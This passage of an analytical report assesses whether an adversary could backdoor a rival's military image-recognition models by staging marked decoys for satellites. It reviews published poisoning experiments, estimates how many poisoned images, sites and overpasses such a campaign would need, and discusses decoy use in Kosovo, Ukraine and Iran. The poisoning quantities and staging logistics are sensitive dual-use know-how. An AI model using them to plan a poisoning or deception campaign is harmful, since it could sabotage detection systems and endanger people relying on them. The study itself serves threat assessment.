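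With 25% of the training images poisoned, six of the seven cues had success rates between 81% and 100% across three types of model. Accuracy on clean faces stayed at 90% or higher. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15 to 25% of the training data.

Earrings did worse because of their position, with success rates between 58% and 85% and a larger loss of accuracy on clean faces. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, success in one model rose from 69% to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, it fell from 99% to 81%. Face-recognition models rely mostly on the face, so they may not learn a cue outside it, even one that people can easily see. With the cue off the face, the model partly associated the volunteers' facial features with the wrong label and then misidentified people in clean photographs, much as TNO's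 detectors misidentified tanks.

Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs left the backdoors' success rate high for the sunglasses and the bandana, which are large. For some of the smaller cues, the success rate fell roughly in step with the model's accuracy on clean faces.

But the models also reacted to objects that merely resembled the cue. Wenger and colleagues tested 26 other accessories on models with a bandana backdoor, and more than half of them set it off in over 50% of photographs. The sunglasses backdoor was more precise because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the model learned to tell glasses from the cue. When the researchers removed those three people from the training data, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses they tested set off the backdoor every time. Vehicles with similar markings might likewise set off a backdoor in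 a military model during testing and reveal that it exists.

In a smaller test, the cue was a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as mugs, backpacks and running shoes. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with 10% of the training images poisoned, and the success rate had already levelled off near 90% with a little over 5% poisoned. This result is less convincing than the one for faces because the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection, while the researchers took the poisoned ones in their own surroundings. The model could have learned to recognise those surroundings in addition to the sticker.

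### Converting rates to counts

A rate converts to a count in one of two ways, depending on whether the attacker replaces clean images or adds to them. If the attacker poisons a share r of a training set of fixed size N, the count is

m = r·N

If the attacker adds poisoned images to n clean ones, as Wenger and colleagues did, the count is

m = r·n / (1 − r)

They used 80% of their 535 clean photographs for training, or about 428. A rate of 15% corresponds to about 75 poisoned photographs, and 25% to about 143. If they split the everyday-object pictures the same way, 10% corresponds to about 96 poisoned images, and 5% to about 45.

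These numbers could support very different predictions for a large dataset. Suppose a rival trains on 100,000 images. The adversary would need about 75 poisoned images, or 0.075% of the training set, if the result of the face experiment depended on the number of poisoned images, but 15,000 if it depended on their share of the training set. Experiments on small datasets can't show which is right, because even a small number of images is a large percentage. TNO's experiment has the same limitation, since it varied the poisoning rate but never the size of the dataset.

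Wenger and colleagues also combined their volunteers' photographs with a collection showing 65 public figures and poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' part. Five of the six cues still succeeded at least 85% of the time, and white tape succeeded 68% of the time. In a few further trials with up to 500 people in the dataset, the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%. The poisoned share of the whole dataset must have been well below 25% in these tests, which suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the dataset. But the researchers did not hold everything else constant. For instance, they retrained five layers of the model instead of two in the trials with up to 500 people.

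### Larger training sets

Two experiments with larger datasets succeeded with a smaller share of poisoned images but a larger number of them. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used image-editing software to add a red flower or a harness to training pictures of dogs, and nuts or a strawberry to training pictures of food. They changed the labels and then tested the models on 100 new photographs for each object, taken with the real object in the scene.

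| Poisoned share of training images | Approximate count | Success with the real object |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 830–1,010 | 59–68% |
| 10% | 1,660–2,030 | 68–79% |
| 20% | 3,330–4,050 | 72–83% |
| 30% | 4,990–6,080 | 81–100% |

The counts are based on all the images in the two collections, 16,643 and 20,250, so they are slightly too high if some were used only for testing.

The attack at 5% succeeded 90% to 97% of the time with edited test pictures, roughly 30 percentage points more than with real objects. When Wang and colleagues printed the poisoned dog pictures and photographed the prints, the success rate of a conventional pasted patch fell from almost 100% to zero, while the flower still worked 98% of the time. Results for pasted patches may therefore be of little use for predicting how well markings work in the field.

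Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, used an arrangement of two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as the cue. They searched COCO, a public collection with 118,287 training images, and found 1,779 that showed this arrangement. They changed the labels but not the images. In one version they relabelled the person as a stop sign, and in another they deleted the person's box so that the detector would learn to ignore people under umbrellas.

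The poisoned images made up 1.5% of the training set. Zhao and colleagues tested the detectors on phone videos of people with umbrellas, filmed in varied lighting, from different angles and at distances of up to 17 metres. The false answer appeared in about 99% of the relevant frames, and in about 95 to 98% when the umbrella's position varied more. The detectors' performance on clean images hardly changed.

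The relabelling attack's success levelled off at poisoning rates above 0.9%, or about 1,065 images. That may be how many examples the detector needs, or it may depend on the share of umbrella pictures that were poisoned. If the remaining umbrella pictures stayed in the training set with correct labels, about 60% of umbrella pictures were poisoned at a rate of 0.9%, and a somewhat lower rate would bring that share below half. The 1,065 figure would then reflect how common umbrellas are in COCO, and a rarer cue might need fewer images.

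The near-perfect success rates also come from thousands of frames taken from only nine videos of a few people and umbrellas, and consecutive frames are almost identical. The backdoor survived changes in light and angle, but the test did not measure how it would perform on thousands of different scenes.

### Making an object disappear

An adversary hiding something would probably prefer the rival's detector to miss it altogether. Zhao and colleagues caused such misses by deleting bounding boxes. Wang and colleagues reported 98% success on another detector, YOLOv4, by poisoning 10% of the training images using digitally inserted cues.

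Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tested several detectors and found that poisoning alone was unreliable for this purpose. The cue was a coloured square about a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, and between 4 and 24 pixels across. In one attack, they deleted the bounding boxes of objects that carried the square. They tested the result on COCO and on a collection of traffic-sign images, with the square in either a consistent or a random place. They also used photographs of real signs with a real square attached.

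| Detector | COCO objects | Traffic signs, consistent position | Traffic signs, random position | Photographs of real marked signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35% | 59% | 28% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| DINO | 97% | 94% | 87% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | 65% | 17% | 36% |

The figures are the share of marked objects that the detector failed to recognise as their true class. The last column is for models that learned the square in a consistent position. For most detectors, raising the poisoning rate did not make the attack work without badly damaging performance on clean images.

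Dunnett and colleagues conclude from these results that data poisoning is not enough to make objects disappear, but their figures for DINO are an exception. On COCO, DINO's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 50 to 38 on clean images. On traffic signs it fell only from 59 to 56, and DINO still failed to detect most of the real marked signs. The conclusion holds for an attacker who does not know which detector the victim uses, although such an attacker could succeed if the detector happened to be vulnerable.

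Dunnett and colleagues attribute some of the variation to how detectors match predictions to labelled objects during training. DINO and YOLO match each object to a single prediction, so a false label directly affects the only prediction for that object. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several predictions to each object, and some of them may remain correct.

The same effect weakens attacks that relabel an object instead of hiding it. On COCO, BadDet made detectors assign the false class to more than 99% of marked objects, but for 45 to 76% of them the detectors also drew a second box with the correct class. An analyst who sees the same vehicle labeled as both a truck and a missile launcher would still know to look at it. According to Dunnett and colleagues, poisoning reliably replaced the true class only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only when more than half of the training images contained a poisoned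 object. That is more than about 1,250 of the roughly 2,500 images in their traffic-sign training set.

The paper's own attack, BadDet+, works on all the detectors but requires control of the training process. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently gives a marked object its true class. On COCO, it made detectors miss 97 to 98% of marked objects. An adversary cannot add this penalty from the ground, because it is part of the victim's training code.

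The cue may be one reason Zhao and colleagues did better with poisoning alone. An umbrella over a person's head is much larger than a square a tenth of the object's width, and the detector could already recognize umbrellas. Zhao and colleagues also used different YOLO versions and a narrower set of test scenes. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

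### When the labels are correct

The experiments most relevant to staged scenes are those in which the attacker doesn't change the labels. Dunnett and colleagues tested one such attack on object detectors, Align, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2023. Align pastes the cue into the background of training images, where there is no object to box, so the labels remain accurate. The detector learns to associate the cue with empty background and may then ignore an object that carries it.

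On COCO, Align made 32% to 38% of marked objects disappear. When Dunnett and colleagues pasted the cue into the training images at random sizes, the share rose to 55% for FCOS, 62% for Faster R-CNN and 80% for DINO. DINO again lost much of its accuracy on clean images.

The attack in Align resembles the marked-decoy example, but the attacker edits the images and can paste several copies of the cue into each one, on plain background instead of on a decoy with flaws of its own. Align shows that a detector can learn to ignore marked objects from correctly labelled images, but not how many photographs of decoys that would take.

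Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used pictures closer to unedited photographs in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They trained face-recognition models on pictures of 10 volunteers. In their simplest attack, which they call naive, some of one person's training pictures showed that person wearing sunglasses and were labeled with the correct name. They then checked whether the model would mistake a second person in sunglasses for the first.

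They tried this with five pairs of people. In four pairs it never worked, whether 5% or 10% of the first person's pictures showed the sunglasses. In the fifth it worked 35% of the time at 5% and 82% of the time at 10%, but the model made the same mistake 26% of the time when trained without poisoned pictures, probably because the first person wore similar glasses in some of the clean ones. When Dao and colleagues removed the training pictures with features most like the cue, the success rate dropped sharply.

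These failures fit the difficulty that Clarke and colleagues describe with correct labels, since the model can rely on the first person's face and ignore the sunglasses. In dirty-label poisoning, the label doesn't match the face, so the model can lower its loss on those images only by using the sunglasses.

These rates are percentages of one person's pictures. With 3,344 clean pictures of 10 people, 10% of one person's pictures is about 30, or roughly 1% of the full training set. Wenger and colleagues' successful dirty-label attack needed about 75 to 143 mislabelled pictures in a smaller set. The naive attack used fewer poisoned pictures, so its failure does not show that 200 or 2,000 correctly labelled pictures would also fail. NIST expects clean-label attacks to need more poisoned samples than dirty-label attacks, but these experiments do not show how many more.

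Pixel editing made a much bigger difference than doubling the number of pictures. Dao and colleagues also calculated small changes to the first person's pictures that imitated the features of the second person in sunglasses. With the strongest method and the larger of two limits on the changes, the attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time when 5% of the first person's pictures were poisoned. In a test on animal pictures, with a tennis ball as the cue, the same method never succeeded more than 36% of the time. The researchers suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which the model needs to recognise a face, while a tennis ball leaves most of a cat visible.

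### Satellite and radar images

All of these experiments used photographs taken mostly from ground level. The smallest square that Dunnett and colleagues used was 4 pixels wide, which would be 1.2 metres on the ground in a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres. TNO's smallest patch, at 10 pixels, would be 3 metres across, about the width of a tank.

Changes in viewpoint and in the scene over time would also make poisoning harder, because the cue has to look similar in the training images and in later ones. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on using physical objects to fool already trained models in overhead imagery, where earlier researchers had identified these changes as the main obstacles. Dunnett and colleagues measured one such effect. Align's success rate fell from 51–62% to 32–38% when the cue's size varied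 with the object instead of matching the size used in training.

Researchers at geoLab, part of William & Mary, a university in Virginia, have been testing attacks on satellite-image models and defences against them since 2019 in the *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*. The project's public description gives no poisoning rates or counts.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (Scharf, Trenti and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from an experiment on radar images, but it does not measure how much of the data an adversary must control. The experiment used MSTAR, a public US military collection of radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other ground vehicles. The researchers trained a classifier on 6,626 images of eight types of vehicle and added faint noise to the background of every image, using a different pattern for each type. They left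 the vehicles and labels unchanged.

The classifier learned to rely on the background. It was right on 99.9% of test images with the same patterns but only 82% of clean ones, compared with 99% for a model trained on unaltered images. In a second test, the researchers changed one background pixel in each image so that its brightness indicated the type of vehicle. Accuracy on clean images was 93%.

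The poisoning rate in this experiment was 100%, so it does not establish a minimum. It does show that a radar classifier can learn a faint correlation even when the labels are correct and the vehicles are undisturbed. However, the pattern was identical in every image of a given type, whereas real ground would vary. The models also kept most of their accuracy on clean images, so they were still using the vehicles themselves.

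Scharf and colleagues note that models trained on MSTAR commonly learn from the background even when nobody has tampered with the data. A rival that photographs one type of vehicle at only one or two bases could accidentally train a model with the same weakness.

### Why the amounts differ so much

Some of the spread in poisoning rates comes only from differences in what is counted. In Dunnett and colleagues' box-deletion attack, the rate is a share of objects. In their relabelling attack, it is a share of images, and each poisoned image contains exactly one poisoned object. If each reconnaissance image of a vehicle park shows 40 vehicles and one of them carries the cue, the adversary has poisoned 2.5% of the objects but 100% of the images.

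The model's starting point also matters. Most of these experiments took a pretrained model and adjusted it on a smaller dataset. Wenger and colleagues retrained only two layers, so the rest of the network could not develop a new detector for the cue. That may be why sunglasses worked so well and earrings did not, since a face-recognition model already responds strongly to anything that covers the eyes. Militaries are likely to build models similarly. Liezenga and colleagues report that pretrained models are spreading to military applications because developing the technology without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

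Dataset size probably explains some of the gap between TNO's weak result and stronger ones elsewhere. Wang and colleagues ran the same type of attack, in which the cue changes the class of every object in the picture, on 19,352 images. With 20% of the images poisoned, they reached 86% success in digital tests, while TNO reached at most 10% at the same rate. Wang and colleagues had up to 3,900 poisoned images, and TNO had 200 to 240. The two experiments also used different cues and detectors. A larger number of poisoned images does not guarantee a stronger backdoor, since the original BadDet attack did worse on COCO than on a much smaller collection.

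The table sets the main results side by side. Counts marked "est." are estimates from the size of the dataset.

| Experiment and cue | Poisoning rate | Poison count | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues: patch in images of military vehicles | 20% of images | 200–240 (est.) | attacker changes them | 5–10% success |
| The same | 40% of images | 400–480 (est.) | attacker changes them | 35–52% success, with heavy loss of clean accuracy |
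| Wenger and colleagues: six objects worn on the face | 25% of images | about 143 | attacker changes them | 81–100% success |
| Wenger and colleagues: sticker on everyday objects | 10% of images | about 96 (est.) | attacker changes them | over 90% success |
| Wang and colleagues: objects in dog and food pictures | 5% of images | 830–1,010 (est.) | attacker changes them | 59–68% success with real objects |
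| Zhao and colleagues: person under an umbrella | 1.5% of images | 1,779 | attacker changes them | 95–99% success on video |
| Dunnett and colleagues: relabelled traffic signs | over 50% of images | over 1,250 (est.) | attacker changes them | reliable on two of four detectors |
| Dunnett and colleagues: Align, cue pasted into backgrounds | not given | not given | correct | 32–80% of objects disappear |
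| Dao and colleagues: unedited pictures with sunglasses | 10% of one person's pictures | about 30 (est.) | correct | 0% success in four pairs, 82% in one |
| Scharf and colleagues: altered radar backgrounds | 100% of images | 6,626 | correct | clean accuracy falls from 99% to 82% |

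## How much of the collected imagery an adversary can stage

Staged scenes will always be a tiny share of the imagery a rival collects, but they could be a large share of its pictures of a weapon that only the adversary owns. For such a weapon, the adversary will find it harder to supply enough staged images than to reach a large share, because the rival has few pictures of the weapon and many of them may show the same vehicle in the same place.

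### A sliver of everything collected

The best public figures on collection come from commercial operators, since governments keep the capacity of their own reconnaissance satellites secret. Vantor (2026), an American company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, puts its capacity at over 3.5 million square kilometres a day in images where each pixel covers about 30 centimetres. It can photograph the same place up to 15 times a day. In early 2025, Vantor (2025) expected its total capacity, which includes coarser images, to exceed 6 million square kilometres a day. European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024) gives 6.6 million for the end of 2024, and a more recent description by Vantor compares the daily total to the landmass of Australia, about 7.7 million. These are capacities, so the area that customers order and that clouds leave visible will be smaller.

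If an adversary ran 100 staged sites of one square kilometre each and Vantor photographed every one once a day, the sites would make up 0.003% of the area Vantor can cover at 30-centimetre resolution. Photographing each site 15 times a day would raise that share to only 0.04%.

The staged share is larger when measured by images instead of area. The newest Vantor satellites photograph a strip 10 kilometres wide, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's guide for researchers, *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. If each image is a square 10 kilometres across, a day's collection comes to about 35,000 images. A hundred staged sites, each in a different image, would appear in 0.3% of them, although each site would fill only a hundredth of its image.

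Satellites also photograph some places more often than others. European Space Imaging says that the six newest satellites nearly doubled Vantor's overall capacity but tripled it over regions in high demand. A missile base therefore gets more pictures than its area would suggest. But pictures of anything staged this year join a very large archive. Via Satellite's *WorldView Legion*, a promotional article from before those satellites flew, puts Vantor's archive at more than 125 petabytes collected over more than two decades.

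These percentages are of little use for estimating the risk of poisoning, because most satellite pictures show farmland, forest or water, while the developers of a vehicle detector need pictures that contain the vehicle. For some vehicles, only one country can supply those pictures.

Drones over a front line mostly look for the enemy, so the enemy's equipment could appear in a large part of their footage. But an army under fire has less freedom than one at peace to arrange its vehicles for the camera.

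### A large share of a rare weapon

The table below uses invented figures for four kinds of training picture. The ceiling is the share of pictures taken where the adversary could have arranged what the camera saw, whether or not it did. The last column assumes that 200 of the pictures show staged scenes.

| What the pictures show | Training pictures | Taken where the adversary could arrange the scene | Ceiling on its share | Share if it stages 200 |
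|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new missile launcher that only the adversary owns | 500 | 500 | 100% | 40% |
| An army truck that 30 countries use | 20,000 | 1,500 | 7.5% | 1% |
| Civilian cars | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Ports in a third country | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | not possible |

The adversary decides what every picture of the launcher shows, because the rival can photograph it only at the adversary's bases, exercises, tests and parades. That control weakens as soon as the adversary sells the launcher abroad. If a buyer's bases add another 500 pictures, the adversary can stage at most 50% of the total.

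The other 29 armies that own the truck supply thousands of ordinary pictures of it, so the adversary has little hope of changing how the model represents the truck in general. A backdoor is still possible in principle, but another army might use a similar marking and lower the cue share. The adversary can prevent that for its own launcher, but not for a vehicle with 30 owners.

Civilian cars matter because armies hide among them. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun 2019) describes Serbian troops in Kosovo driving confiscated civilian vehicles from village to village. NATO's rules barred airstrikes on such vehicles. To poison how a model recognizes cars, an army would have to mark cars that belong to other people, and its rival has pictures of cars from everywhere. In a third country's ports, an adversary could add at most a visiting ship of its own.

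Iran's missile launchers are an example of a rare class. Israel claims to have destroyed more than 300 of them, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. In March 2026 Israeli officials put the share destroyed at roughly two-thirds, up from 60% a week earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). If both figures date from about the same time, Iran started with roughly 450 to 500 launchers.

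With a class that small, a few dozen decoys can dominate the pictures, because real launchers spend much of their time under cover. Let D be the number of decoys and R the number of real launchers, and let d and r be the fractions of time that each kind stands in the open. The share of decoys among the launcher-shaped objects that a camera sees is then

decoy share = D·d / (D·d + R·r)

If a country has 500 real launchers that are each in the open 2% of the time, an average of 10 are visible from above at any moment. If it also has 50 decoys that are always in the open, decoys make up 9% of all its launcher-shaped objects but 83% of the visible ones. The 2% is invented, and the real figure would probably vary a lot between peacetime exercises and war.

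Hiding the real launchers raises the decoys' share, but a rival with almost no pictures of real launchers may be unable to train a useful launcher detector, which would leave the adversary with no model to poison.

A weapon's rarity also limits how many poisoned images an adversary can stage. If a new launcher has been photographed 40 times, the adversary could control every picture and still fall short of the roughly 75 poisoned images at the low end of most image experiments. It would then have to put more launchers or decoys in view, or leave them there longer, and either would make the weapon less rare in the imagery.

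### What decoy campaigns have sustained

To judge whether a state could deploy enough decoys, it would help to know how many decoys militaries built in past campaigns, how many of those the enemy photographed, and how many it mistook for real targets. Public reports mostly cover the last number, because bombs wasted on decoys are evidence of it.

Kosovo in 1999 is the best-documented case. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and afterwards checked its pilots' claims about mobile targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) reports that 25 of the 1,102 strikes that the review validated had hit decoys, or about 2%. For tanks and self-propelled guns there is a fuller breakdown in The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*:

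| Outcome of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns | Number |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found at the site | 26 |
| Confirmed by multiple sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another strike | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

Decoys account for 5% of these reports. The figure would be 38% if every strike that NATO could not confirm had also hit a decoy, but many of those bombs could have missed or damaged vehicles that the Serbs later removed.

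These numbers are disputed. A later article in The Independent describes an internal US Air Force report, obtained by *Newsweek*, that logged only 58 accurate strikes, against 744 that NATO had called confirmed. Rebecca Grant rejects that version in Air & Space Forces Magazine, but she had worked as a consultant to the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. The figure of 25 counts only strikes on decoys that the reviewers recognised. Serbian forces could have built many more, and Haun, who flew 28 missions over Kosovo, saw decoys multiply as the war went on.

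The decoys were also cheap. According to The Independent, Serbian forces made dummy weapons out of logs and wheels, and NATO "destroyed" one fake bridge many times. A dummy made of logs might fool a pilot with binoculars above 10,000 feet, but that is little evidence that it would fool an analyst with time and a sharp satellite picture.

Some of the deception in Kosovo involved no dummy vehicles. Haun attacked a large metal barn after seeing mud tracks that led to it from empty earth berms that looked like tank positions. When he went back in 2010, witnesses on the ground did not confirm what he had reported. Tracks and berms can lead a pilot to waste a bomb, but images of them contain no tank for a detector to train on.

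In 2022 Ukrainian forces put out wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. That count doesn't show how many copies were in the field. Evidence on Russian painted decoys is thinner. ProPakistani's *Iran Reportedly Use Decoys of F-14 Fighter Jets to Trick US-Israel Airstrikes* (2026) mentions large ground paintings that Russia reportedly used in 2023 to mislead satellites and reconnaissance aircraft. A painting costs little but can't be moved, so it appears against only one background.

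Iran used enough decoys in the 2026 war to worry US intelligence, though nobody has published a count. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, relaying a *New York Times* report, says that US forces struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks and that many of the locations probably held dummy installations. *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck* reports that Washington is unsure how many launchers it destroyed because of the decoys.

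American and Israeli damage figures differ because the two countries counted buried launchers differently, so the gap can't be used to estimate the number of decoys. US intelligence thought that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israel thought that 20 to 25% were still operational. According to Israel Hayom (2026), the American figure includes launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, while Israel counted launchers trapped in tunnels as out of action.

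Pictures on social media are no more reliable. A widely shared "satellite" image of aircraft painted on an Iranian airfield was made with AI, as both Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* and SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found. SEE Check adds that no official source has confirmed a related claim that an Israeli strike hit a decoy helicopter. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes fake satellite images as a new type of deception in this war.

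The closest match to a staged scene in the sense used here is an Israeli and American operation. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* reports that, before the first strikes, the two countries set out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets at their bases and staged manoeuvres with armoured vehicles to mislead Iranian analysts studying satellite images. So states do build scenes for an opponent's satellites and coordinate them across several bases. However, this operation needed to work only until the attack began, while a poisoning campaign would have to last through years of data collection.

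All of these decoys were meant to pass as real, so they are limited evidence about the marked-decoy attack, which needs decoys that the rival's analysts recognise as fake.

Decoys that fool analysts could also damage a detector without any secret marking. Suppose analysts label every launcher-shaped object as a launcher, and 83% of those objects are decoys. A detector trained on these pictures would learn mostly what decoys look like. It would probably find other decoys well, but it might be worse at finding real launchers wherever the two differ. The adversary might cause this unintentionally by protecting its launchers as usual. This could only happen with a rare class, since 50 mislabelled decoys would be too few to matter among 20,000 pictures of a common truck. The size of the effect is unknown, and it could be slight if the decoys are close copies.

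### A hundred pictures of one decoy

One stationary decoy at a site that satellites photograph 15 times a day could appear in 5,475 pictures a year, more than the number of poisoned images in most of the successful image experiments. Vantor plans new satellites that would let it revisit sites five times as often. But the decoy pictures would all show the same scene, while the images in the experiments usually showed many different ones, so the same number of poisoned images means much less here.

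Reviewers of the Kosovo strikes faced a similar problem and logged a claimed hit as a multiple strike if it was within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. CBS News (1999) reports that NATO lowered its totals partly because pilots had hit some of the same targets several times.

Statisticians have a standard formula for surveys in which some answers come from the same household and so resemble each other. It can give a rough idea of the problem here. If n pictures come from sites that were each photographed m times, and ρ is the correlation between two pictures of the same site, the number of independent pictures they are worth is about

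n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Every picture counts in full when ρ is 0, and all the pictures of a site together count as one when ρ is 1. The table shows this for 100 pictures.

| How the 100 pictures are spread | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 100 pictures | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 sites, 20 pictures each | 10 | 6 |
| 20 sites, 5 pictures each | 33 | 22 |
| 100 sites, 1 picture each | 100 | 100 |

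Images of one site are never worth more than 1/ρ independent pictures, however often a satellite returns. To stage the equivalent of 250 independent pictures, the adversary would need at least 125 different sites if ρ is 0.5 and at least 225 if it is 0.9.

The formula was designed for averages, not neural networks, and the values of ρ are guesses. A network adjusts its weights every time it trains on a picture, including the hundredth picture of the same decoy, so repetition still has some value to the adversary. But the marking, concrete, fence and nearby trees appear together in every picture of the site, and the model could use any of them to predict that there is nothing to detect. In wartime the marking will be on a real launcher somewhere else, where whatever the model learned about the fence will not help the adversary. This is a realistic risk, since the radar classifiers relied on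 background instead of vehicles.

The adversary has to vary everything in the images except the marking. Some of this variation takes no effort. Vantor's newer satellites take pictures from dawn to dusk, so the light and shadows change, and the viewing angle changes when a satellite passes on a different track. Crews can turn a decoy to face another way in minutes. The seasons also change the scene without any work, but capturing all of them takes a year, and snow or mud may cover the marking for part of that time.

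The adversary's main effort goes into putting decoys in new places and against new backgrounds. If it has 25 decoys and moves each to a new location once a month, it gets 250 arrangements in ten months. If each move takes six people one day, the whole programme takes 1,500 working days, or about a year's work for six people. An army could supply even ten times that much labour. This estimate leaves out arrangements that no satellite photographs or that never reach a training set, and making up for those losses could multiply the number of moves several times.

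Finding 250 suitable locations could be harder than paying for the moves. A missile launcher in the middle of a wheat field would attract an analyst's attention, so the decoys have to stand where real launchers might. Placing them where real launchers do stand would reveal those positions to the rival, but if they stand elsewhere, the model could also use location to distinguish decoys from real launchers.

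### What years of staging would cost

Buying the decoys is probably a minor part of the effort. The adversary would also have to arrange its real equipment, and change the habits of the people who operate it, to fit the deception.

A good decoy of a secret launcher reveals the launcher's size and shape. The adversary also has to let the rival photograph some real, unmarked launchers that it would rather hide. Every such picture helps the rival's human analysts, whom the poisoning does not affect.

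The real launchers must not carry the marking before the war, so crews can't practise applying it outdoors or drive to an exercise with it on. If a single marked launcher stood in the open for two weeks at a site that satellites photographed 15 times a day, it would appear in 210 pictures. If those and 250 pictures of marked decoys all entered the training set, the share of marked pictures that show decoys would fall from 100% to 54%. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because the 210 pictures would be near-copies of each other.

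The association also has to last. Haun found that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days before the enemy adapted, but that was in combat, where each side quickly learned whether a trick had worked. A rival in peacetime has much less reason to notice a marking on some decoys, but the adversary also has to keep paying for the scheme with no sign that it is working. Over five or ten years, paint schemes change, new versions of the launcher replace old ones, and officers who know why the marking matters move to other posts. If the rival updates its model using only recent pictures, the adversary has to keep staging even after it has staged enough, because later training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor.

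The marking gets harder to keep secret with every unit involved. The crews who move the decoys don't need to know its purpose, but in wartime somebody has to order it applied to several hundred real launchers at short notice. The model will still detect any launcher left unmarked. And if the rival has learned about the marking by then, its analysts can use it to search for the launchers.

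## What an adversary must know about when images are taken

An adversary that leaves a decoy in the open for weeks does not need to know when satellites pass, because the rival will probably photograph it eventually. Overpass times matter more for work the adversary wants to hide, such as moving decoys or trying out the marking on real vehicles. Anyone can predict most orbits, but larger satellite fleets have shortened the gaps between overpasses, and no public source shows which overpasses produce a picture.

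### When a satellite passes overhead

The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on its height. For a circular orbit at height h, the period is

T = 2π √((R + h)³ / μ)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,378 km, and μ is a constant for the strength of the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². At 500 km, a common height for imaging satellites, T is about 95 minutes, so the satellite makes about 15 circuits a day. The Earth turns almost 24 degrees during each one. Each circuit therefore crosses the equator about 2,600 km west of the one before.

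Landsat 9, a civil satellite that the US Geological Survey operates, follows a regular schedule. It orbits at 705 km, circles the Earth every 99 minutes and photographs a strip 185 km wide directly below it. After 233 circuits, which take 16 days, it repeats the same tracks. These are about 172 km apart at the equator, slightly less than the width of the strip, so the satellite passes over almost every place on land at least once every 16 days. Its pixels are 15 to 30 metres across, too coarse to show vehicles, but the orbits of sharper satellites follow the same rules.

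Landsat 9 crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local time on every daylight pass. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swings the plane of a satellite's orbit around. If the orbit is inclined at about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane swings by about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's movement around the Sun. Engineers call this a sun-synchronous orbit. Operators like it because the light is similar in every picture of a place, but it also lets people on the ground know roughly what time of day to expect the satellite.

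Landsat 9 normally looks straight down, but most satellites that take detailed pictures can tilt to the side. At a height of 500 km, a satellite that tilts up to 45 degrees can reach places about 520 km to either side of its track. This band, about 1,040 km wide, covers 40% of the distance between one daylight track and the next at the equator, so the satellite can photograph a given place there about two days in five. It can do so more often at higher latitudes, where the tracks are closer together. Pictures get coarser as the satellite tilts farther, because the target is farther away.

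### From an overpass to a usable picture

An overpass is only an opportunity. To produce a usable picture, the operator has to task the satellite to photograph that place, the sky has to be clear enough, and the sensor has to be available, which means working, with power and storage to spare. If the chances of these are q₁, q₂ and q₃, then the chance of a usable picture from one overpass is

p = q₁ · q₂ · q₃

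and the chance of at least one usable picture from k overpasses is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

As an invented example, suppose the operator tasks the satellite on 30% of overpasses, the sky is clear half the time and the sensor is available 90% of the time. Then p = 13.5% for an ordinary camera. Radar works through cloud, so q₂ is 1 for a radar satellite and p rises to 27%.

| Overpasses | Chance of at least one usable camera picture | Chance of at least one usable radar picture |
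|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 52% | 79% |
| 10 | 77% | 96% |
| 30 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each of the 250 decoy arrangements in the earlier example stood through ten camera overpasses, the rival would photograph about 190 of them. The adversary would have to stage about 325 to get 250 into the rival's pictures.

The table treats overpasses as independent, but they usually are not. Cloud can last for days, and a rival with no interest in a site will ignore it every time. Suppose the rival tasks its satellites on 60% of overpasses at half of the sites and never at the others. It still tasks them on 30% of overpasses on average, but after ten overpasses it has pictures of only 48% of the sites instead of 77%, and more overpasses cannot raise that above 50%. An adversary would therefore benefit more from knowing which places the rival watches than from knowing exactly when its satellites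 pass.

A few operators do not need to choose which places to photograph. The American company Planet photographs nearly all of the world's land every day, but its pixels are 3 to 4 metres across, so a 12-metre launcher would be only three or four pixels long.

### What an outsider can predict

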